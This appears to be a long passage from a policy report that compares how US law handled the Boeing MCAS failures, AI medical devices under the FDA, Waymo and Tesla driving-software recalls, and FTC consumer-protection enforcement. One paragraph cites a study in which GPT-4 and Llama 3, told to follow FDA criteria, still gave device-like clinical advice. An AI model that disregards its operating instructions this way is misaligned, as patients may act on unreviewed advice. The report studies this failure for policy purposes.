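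The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the design and the agency has too few engineers. By the end of the project, it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about the system was scattered across the certification documents, and Boeing had not updated all of them as the design changed.

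The FAA approved the MAX, the 12th derivative model of the 737, in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Such a review concentrates on what has changed. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the changes look small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX.

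The committee's final report blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees representing the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists these causes and says competition from Airbus's A320neo drove much of the production pressure. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the safety board, the international panel and Indonesia's accident investigators had already reached similar conclusions about the single sensor or the assumptions about pilots.

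The response to the first crash was also inadequate. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to stop runaway trim and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That winter, the agency estimated that about 15 more MAX aircraft could crash over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The FAA had the power to ground the fleet but did not use it until after the second crash.

### The 2020 reform

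Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them. The agency may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with that work. Large manufacturers must run a formal system for finding and managing safety risks.

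Boeing's repair of MCAS was simple by comparison. The software now compares both sensors, switches itself off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. The FAA tested the repaired aircraft far more thoroughly than the original. In June 2019 its pilots found in a simulator that a rare computer fault could also push the nose down faster than some of them could react. Boeing then changed the flight computers so that each checks the other. The test caught this danger before it harmed passengers. The FAA had the same legal powers in 2017, but this time its examiners looked harder and ran the tests themselves.

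Few airliners go through certification in any decade, so it is too early to know how well the reform works for new designs. Its effect on manufacturing looks disappointing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place, and the safety board later criticised both Boeing's supervision and the FAA's enforcement.

Fatal accidents on large airliners have fallen to well under one per million flights, under the same regulator and much the same rules. Defenders of existing law can fairly cite this record, but it supports a particular kind of law. Airliners have detailed technical rules, licensed pilots, compulsory reporting and public investigators who examine every crash, while no general-purpose AI system faces anything similar.

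### What carries over from MCAS to AI

The mistake about pilots is the one that applies most to AI. Many AI systems look safe on paper because a person is supposed to catch their errors, but a hazard assessment can overestimate how reliably that person will do so. The test should include the confusion that would accompany a real failure. Approval also has to be reviewed as the software changes. MCAS is an example, since the version on the planes that crashed was much more powerful than the one Boeing first assessed.

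MCAS differs from a neural network that reads scans in how examiners could find a fault. Engineers had written every rule in MCAS, so anyone with the complete design could have worked out what would happen if the sensor gave a wrong reading, without flying the aircraft. The neural network has no such list of rules, so examiners have to run it on sample cases and hope these include the patients it handles badly. Full disclosure of the design would therefore help them less than it would have helped the FAA.

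Aviation has mostly kept learned software out of critical functions. Its software standards call for developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which they can't do for the weights of a neural network. The law covers such networks, but in practice it has come close to banning them from critical functions in aircraft, while medical regulators have allowed them in devices.

### How an AI device reaches American patients

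The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because it finds devices by searching public documents for AI-related terms. Most of the listed devices analyze medical images. None used generative AI as of September, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

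Nearly all of these devices came through a route called 510(k), after a section of the device statute. The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and test data must show it is at least as safe and effective as the older device. When the list held 1,247 devices, 1,195 (96 percent) had taken this route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

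Suppose a company has software that marks possible tumours on lung scans. It finds an earlier product that does the same job, runs both on stored scans with known diagnoses, and submits the comparison. It may never have to test how radiologists perform with the new software on live patients. If the earlier product was itself cleared by comparison with a still older one, the last device tested in a clinical trial may be several generations back, or no device in the chain may have been tested in one.

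Full approval is harder to get because the maker must show that the particular device is safe and effective. The FDA reserves it for the riskiest devices and usually expects clinical trials. Very few AI devices have gone through it, so the protection from injury suits under *Riegel v. Medtronic* covers very few of them.

The maker of AI software may want to retrain it every few months, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new clearance. Since 2022 the statute has also allowed a predetermined change control plan. The maker of the lung software could describe in advance that it will retrain on scans from new hospitals, name the tests each version must pass, and explain how it will handle new risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release versions that stay within it without asking again. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of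 Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes such updates as "pre-authorised" and "bounded". The bounds matter most, because under such a plan Boeing would have had to return to the regulator before quadrupling the power of MCAS, provided that someone had recognised the change as outside the plan.

It is hard to say how many dangerous AI devices the FDA's checks before sale have stopped. The agency lists the devices it authorises, but it generally keeps failed applications confidential, and some companies withdraw or improve a product when reviewers ask difficult questions. So most of the available evidence is about problems that appeared after clearance.

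### What the recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Of these recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 were for delayed or lost functions. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

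The finding that drew the most attention was that 79 recalls, or 43.4 percent, came within a year of clearance. According to the paper, this is about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The percentage describes when recalls happened among the small minority of devices that had any, so it does not show that AI devices are twice as likely to fail.

Many of the devices are new, which also inflates the share of recalls that came early. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024 alone, and none of them could have had a third-year recall by the time the researchers looked. Lee and colleagues also report a measure that allows for this, the share of devices still free of recalls after a given time. It was 96.6 percent after one year, 93.5 percent after three and 91.8 percent after five. Problems still tended to appear early on this measure, with about 3.4 percent of devices having their first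 recall in the first year, roughly 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and 0.9 percent a year over the two after that.

Lee and colleagues then compared recalls among devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, tests on past patient data, or a prospective trial. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for specialty, clearance year and type of company. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for devices tested on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial.

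This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the 510(k) route lets through problems that testing on patients would find. A company may have validated its device without the public summary mentioning it. Companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, so requiring a trial might fix only part of the problem. Recalls were even more strongly associated with company type. Publicly traded firms made 53.2 percent of the devices but had 91.8 percent of the recalls. The paper suggests that investors' pressure for quick launches may be responsible. The difference may also arise because large firms sell more units and have better systems for spotting faults.

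Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and also found more recalls where information on clinical studies was missing. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated recall hazard 3.3 times as high as other devices, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true effect could be nil or very large. The two studies draw on largely the same devices and FDA records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be.

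A recall count has other limits. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault could appear several times. Some of the recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards that may have been unrelated to the AI. The count also excluded software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the paper's numbers, but did not identify an error in them.

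This software's mistakes can be hard to notice. If it misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the patient may learn of the cancer a year later, and nobody may connect the delay with the software. A low recall rate could therefore mean that the devices are safe or that hospitals aren't detecting the devices' mistakes. A high rate could even be a good sign, if companies are checking their products and correcting them quickly.

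### The TruDi reports

Injury reports cover some of what recalls miss, but they are harder to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon picks.

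Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the reports the FDA received before and after the AI was added. In about three years without the AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the AI was added, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people had allegedly been injured by November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One described a puncture at the base of the skull.

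These reports are unconfirmed. The FDA sometimes receives several about one incident, and it warns that the reports can't establish a cause. Calculating a rate would require the number of operations in each period, because a product that becomes more popular will attract more reports even if it gets no worse.

Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit also claims that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology and ignored a surgeon's warning. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court's protective order covers much of the supporting material. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to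 any alleged injury.

The FDA has documented one related fault. In September 2023, Acclarent began correcting 141 systems because the screen could show the tip of one type of scraping instrument in the wrong place, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). The error could cause injuries including a cerebrospinal fluid leak and damage to the skull base. The agency attributed the fault to a "software design change". Its record does not mention AI, and both lawsuits concern balloon procedures, so the recall doesn't prove either patient's case. It does show that a software change introduced a dangerous error into a cleared device, and that the correction came only after hospitals had the new version.

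Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports alleged that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and said that its device had missed one event, that some of the others came from problems displaying data, and that no patient was harmed. Outsiders can't easily check either the reports or Medtronic's answer.

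The FDA also has fewer people checking AI devices. One unit of about 40 AI scientists tried to "break" the models that companies submitted. Current and former staff told Reuters that the unit lost about 15 of those scientists in early 2025 and that some reviewers' workloads nearly doubled. A health department spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices and is still recruiting. The standards may well be the same, but reviewers with nearly twice the work will probably find fewer faults.

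### Chatbots without a medical purpose

All of these checks depend on the maker accepting that its product is a medical device. American law defines a device largely by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot declares no such purpose and usually tells users not to rely on it for medical decisions, though many do. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that consumer chatbots were outside the FDA's purview.

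Unlike the maker of a table saw, a chatbot's maker can avoid this review entirely by declaring a non-medical purpose, no matter how foreseeable medical use is. The FDA may consider advertising and other evidence of what a company intends, but a company that keeps its marketing general leaves the agency little evidence of medical intent.

Congress drew a second boundary in 2016, for software that helps health professionals make decisions. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

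1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgment with recommendations.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

If a doctor asks a chatbot for treatment options for a patient with long-standing arthritis, a list with references would probably meet the conditions. But if the patient is in shock and the chatbot names one drug and a dose to give immediately, it fails the fourth condition, because the FDA thinks a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Its rule avoids the mistake Boeing made about pilots. The FDA also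 treats software meant to make recommendations directly to patients as a device.

The difficulty is that one chatbot can give all of these answers in an afternoon. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024; published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025) tested whether instructions could stop a model from giving device-like advice. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to follow the FDA's criteria and then presented clinical scenarios. Both models still readily gave device-like advice in a range of scenarios.

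Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones follow instructions better, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots would go outside the FDA's criteria. Better instruction-following would not settle the legal question, though, because a consumer chatbot ordinarily has no instruction to stay within those criteria, and a user with chest pain wants the specific answer that the criteria would forbid.

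There are reasonable arguments for leaving general chatbots out of FDA review. Medical textbooks and search engines also inform patients without clearance, and some people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask. Reviewing a general model for every condition a user might mention would be impossible under current procedures. But a textbook doesn't give a patient a plan based on their own symptoms, which is why the FDA reviews specialised software that does. A company that builds a careful symptom checker and states its medical purpose may now face more scrutiny than one whose general chatbot gives the same advice.

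### New guidance and an unanswered question about powers

The FDA loosened its approach in January 2026. Its earlier guidance treated software that gave doctors a single recommendation or a risk score as a device. Now the agency does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) gives the example of software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours still needs review. It isn't clear where the line falls between the two.

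This is enforcement discretion, so the software is still legally a device, and the FDA can start enforcing the law without new legislation. Such software is hard to classify when assessing whether existing law covers AI, because the law applies but the FDA has announced that it won't enforce it.

New guidance on wellness products went further by letting a wearable estimate blood pressure without review if the maker sells it only for wellness and meets several other conditions. The device may suggest that the user see a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and welcome much of the change, expect this to confuse consumers. They also wonder whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since unvalidated risk scores can harm patients. The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment. A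 day later it withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

The FDA is still working out how to assess generative AI in medical devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026. Reviewers would rate a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the agency is considering an assessment modelled on medical training, with benchmark tests of knowledge and safety followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Developers of general-purpose models could also give the agency confidential files about their models to help it review devices that other companies build on them.

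The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating devices on both scales, but asks the FDA not to extend the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition. By contrast, a policy director at Generation Patient, a patient advocacy group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

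The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. A pilot programme already lets some companies, including one whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. This approach could suit software that changes often and could reveal failures that no benchmark would. But it would rely more on monitoring after sale, the weakest part of the present system, which depends on incomplete injury reports and on companies noticing their own mistakes.

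The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* expressly leaves open whether the agency's existing legal powers would be enough for these ideas. Lenz thinks that the proposed checks before sale fit within existing processes but that the monitoring after sale may require new authority from Congress.

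## Recall files: self-driving and driver-assistance software

No American agency approves a car before it goes on sale, although regulators do examine airliners before they carry passengers. Under a 1966 statute, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes those standards, mostly deals with dangerous vehicles after people are driving them.

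The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and include no driving test for software. But a manufacturer must recall and repair a vehicle that has a safety defect, even if the vehicle meets every standard. This duty applies equally to a fault in driving software and a cracked axle. Self-driving cars therefore show how well existing law works when it relies almost entirely on recalls.

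### How NHTSA investigates

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in complaints, crash reports and the news. If something seems dangerous, it opens a preliminary evaluation. Staff question the maker and look for similar incidents. If they are still concerned, they begin an engineering analysis, a longer study of the cause and the risk. They then either close the file or press for a recall. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, and the company can fight the order in court, but most companies agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. The press calls these recalls voluntary, although a maker that concludes its vehicle has a safety defect must by law report and fix it. NHTSA can later open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

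NHTSA can demand a lot of information during an investigation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, agency staff asked for the following on each relevant incident: video, the software version, how Waymo learned of the incident, and an explanation of what the software did. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

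Since 2021 a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. In a June letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained of two gaps in this order. Companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. They also don't have to report dangerous driving that causes no crash. NHTSA has described the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and the second gap matters more for that purpose.

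### Recalls without a garage

When the defect is in software, the maker can usually send the repair wirelessly. Every car can have it within days, whereas in ordinary recalls many owners never bring the car in. The legal label "recall" still matters for such updates, although Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the word out of date for them. Under a recall, the maker must file a public report on the defect and the remedy. Otherwise a company could remove a dangerous fault without outsiders learning that it had existed.

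Fast updates can also introduce new faults in cars that drove safely a month earlier, because NHTSA doesn't approve the original software or its updates before release.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A new software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past to clear the way.

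| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known incident from the fault; a Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta on the same date |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
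| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E-084 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass stopped buses in Austin |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo had finished the repair more than three weeks before it filed the recall. It owned every affected car, so it had no other owners to notify. The filing added a public explanation and gave NHTSA a date against which to judge the fix.

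Waymo's monitoring detected the first known incident, and its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. NHTSA, however, learned of the problem from the news. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, showed video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, NHTSA staff noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were likely.

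Most of the later evidence came from the Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses. The district had documented 19 violations by early December and 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo's filing lists 12 related citations and no collisions. The standing order did not require a report without a collision, so the same violations could easily have gone unnoticed in a city without cameras on its buses.

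Strong evidence indicates that the recall did not end the problem. The Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of those may have happened while Waymo was still rolling out the update, but the January incidents came two months later.

One of them suggests why a correct repair might not be enough. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus picking up students. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were out. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does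 not yet give a probable cause. Five human drivers illegally passed the same bus.

The November update changed how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put, but it could not correct a remote worker's mistake. Because a recall report defines a defect by its technical cause, Waymo may have fixed the fault it described while children at the bus stop faced the same danger, a car failing to stop, for another reason.

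NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Its recall query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's vehicles.

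The weekly rate of school bus incidents could have fallen a good deal after the fix, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came later. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was probably much longer. Outsiders can't check the rate because NHTSA is treating the total count as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That would be encouraging if it reflects better driving, but a car can also avoid a citation because no camera or police officer caught it.

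### A recall before the repair existed

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it, and the flood swept the car into a creek. Waymo restricted its operations that day and decided four days later to recall all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall filing, leaves the space for the cause of the defect blank.

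Waymo did not yet have a permanent repair. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which has the heading "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires an amended report describing the repair.

Nine days later, another empty Waymo car got stuck in a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo was relying partly on National Weather Service flood alerts, but the car reached the water before any alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo then halted service in five cities, as TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. It resumed service in Atlanta after about a week, according to Witherite Law Group, an injury law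 firm that cites local press coverage.

The recall filing describes limits on where and when Waymo's cars could drive, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods. The software patch didn’t work* attributes the problem to a failed patch. The limits failed because they depended on a warning that came too late. The permanent remedy was still under development as of the 11 May letter, which gives the recall's last confirmed official status.

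Filing a recall before the repair is finished is better than waiting, because the public and the regulator learn about the danger sooner. The risk is that the cars keep driving under a temporary measure that nobody outside the company has tested.

Waymo was more cautious with its next recall, which concerned freeway construction zones. In April, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to help the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. It largely kept its cars away from the danger until it had a repair,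 which is much easier for a company that owns and operates the whole fleet.

### Tesla's drivers and Tesla's data

Tesla mostly sells its cars to people who must supervise the software. In December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles, nearly every Tesla on American roads, over Autopilot, which steers and controls speed. NHTSA had been investigating since 2021 and thought Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's software update made the warnings more prominent and added further checks on drivers' attention. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall.

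When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it said that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It immediately opened a recall query, because updated cars were still crashing and its own tests had raised doubts. Owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off again. The agency soon told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update. The query was still open more than a year later.

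This problem is harder to fix with a software update than Waymo's, because an update can correct a faulty rule but can only encourage a driver to watch the road. The same weakness was at issue in the $243 million verdict against Tesla.

NHTSA's other main concern is Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also needs a driver's supervision. Its name featured in California's marketing case against the company. The system relies entirely on cameras, so sun glare, fog or dust can impair its view. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four crashes in such conditions. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis after identifying nine, one of them fatal. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) notes that this step could eventually give the agency a basis for seeking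 a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains the agency's concern that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an improvement on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. Without a recall report, NHTSA still had no information in March 2026 on when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it.

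Nine incidents are few for a system in millions of cars, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA had also begun examining why some of Tesla's crash reports arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

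The two senators also warn that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the worst crashes may be the easiest to miss. They object that Tesla's public safety statistics count a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on in the last five seconds before impact, compared with 30 seconds under the standing order. If a driver took control ten seconds before impact to escape a dangerous situation, Tesla's figures would leave out the crash. Tesla also compares its count of crashes in which airbags deployed with a broader federal count of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which makes its record look better.

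The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and had not led to a recall by late July 2026, when ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) described NHTSA's latest request for information. The agency wanted the records behind an internal Tesla document titled something like "Radar saves us", which may show what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras when it stopped using radar. It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) describes a separate investigation, opened in October 2025, into about 2.88 million vehicles over running red lights and driving in the wrong lane.

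### What Cruise left out

A regulator that depends on companies for information can be misled by a company that leaves out facts. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

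Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but had connection problems and did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in the state, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

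In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash. It estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testing before launch might well have missed a fault that rare, which is a good reason to have recalls. But a recall requires an accurate report of what the car did.

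The penalties against Cruise were small for a company of its size. NHTSA imposed $1.5 million, California's utilities commission $112,500, and federal prosecutors a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing its permits and the public's trust probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

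Waymo was more forthcoming after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency about the collision the same day, and the agency opened an investigation.

### Fewer injuries, despite the recalls

Recalls alone make Waymo's cars look worse than they probably are. When the company announced the school bus recall, it told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, or about 92 percent fewer. Its researchers had earlier found the same percentage reduction over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, along with 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

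Waymo produced these figures itself and chose which human drivers to compare with. But it publishes its mileage, which NHTSA does not require, so outsiders can check much of the calculation against its crash reports. Deaths are harder to compare because American drivers average only a little over one per 100 million miles, a total Waymo passed in July 2025.

If the injury figures are roughly right, Waymo's cars have prevented many injuries, despite three recalls between December 2025 and June 2026. This counts in favour of existing law, because a system that required proof of safety in every situation before launch might have kept these cars off the road for years, while people went on driving at their usual level of risk.

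A good average does not excuse a fault the company can fix, though. Drivers rarely hit children at stopped school buses, so a fleet could pass such buses regularly for years without much effect on its injury rate. A more useful figure would be how often Waymo cars pass the stopped buses they encounter, before and after the update. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car had encountered, but the answer isn't public.

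A faulty software release can also affect thousands of cars before anyone notices, whereas a careless driver endangers others with one car at a time. In one region, seven cars drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day. A repair can reach cars as quickly as the fault did, so detecting the fault and acting on it quickly matters a great deal.

### Who can stop the cars

California officials acted against Cruise 22 days after the crash because the state requires a special permit for driverless cars and could suspend it. The Austin school district had no such power, and Texas law also bars cities from regulating driverless cars. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, but Waymo refused. NHTSA did not open a formal query into whether the fix had worked until almost a year after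 Waymo finished installing it.

California's permits exist because the state wrote rules for self-driving cars. This counts against the claim that existing law is sufficient, since general vehicle law already covered Cruise's cars but did not take them off the road as quickly. The standing order on crash reports is also specific to automated driving, but NHTSA issued it under its general powers, without a new statute. The senators want the agency to extend the order to mileage, traffic violations and incidents involving school buses. If it did, the agency might learn of the next fault of this kind before the local news reported it.

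## Agency enforcement: deception cases, state lawsuits and AI toys

NHTSA can order a recall over a car's driving software, but no American agency has equivalent power over an ordinary chatbot. Regulators mostly rely on consumer protection law instead. The main federal statute is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar laws.

### What the FTC has to prove

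To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to the consumer's decisions. It doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to mislead. Unfairness is harder to prove because the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the injury must outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition.

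Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives wrong drug doses. If the company advertised it as being as reliable as a pharmacist, the FTC could ask for the tests behind that claim, and a company with none would probably lose. Without such a claim, the FTC would have to estimate the injuries, explain why users could not have checked the dose elsewhere, and weigh the harm against the benefit to users who got correct answers. That is close to the risk-utility test for a design defect, and there is no agreed standard for an acceptable chatbot error rate.

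A deception case is easier because the company's own advertising supplies the standard. This helps explain why the FTC's earlier AI work, as Inside Privacy (2026) describes it, focused largely on claims about what products could do. But a company can avoid such a case by promising less, without making its product safer. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order, so the FTC has a strong reason to settle and get one.

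### Rite Aid, Evolv and DoNotPay

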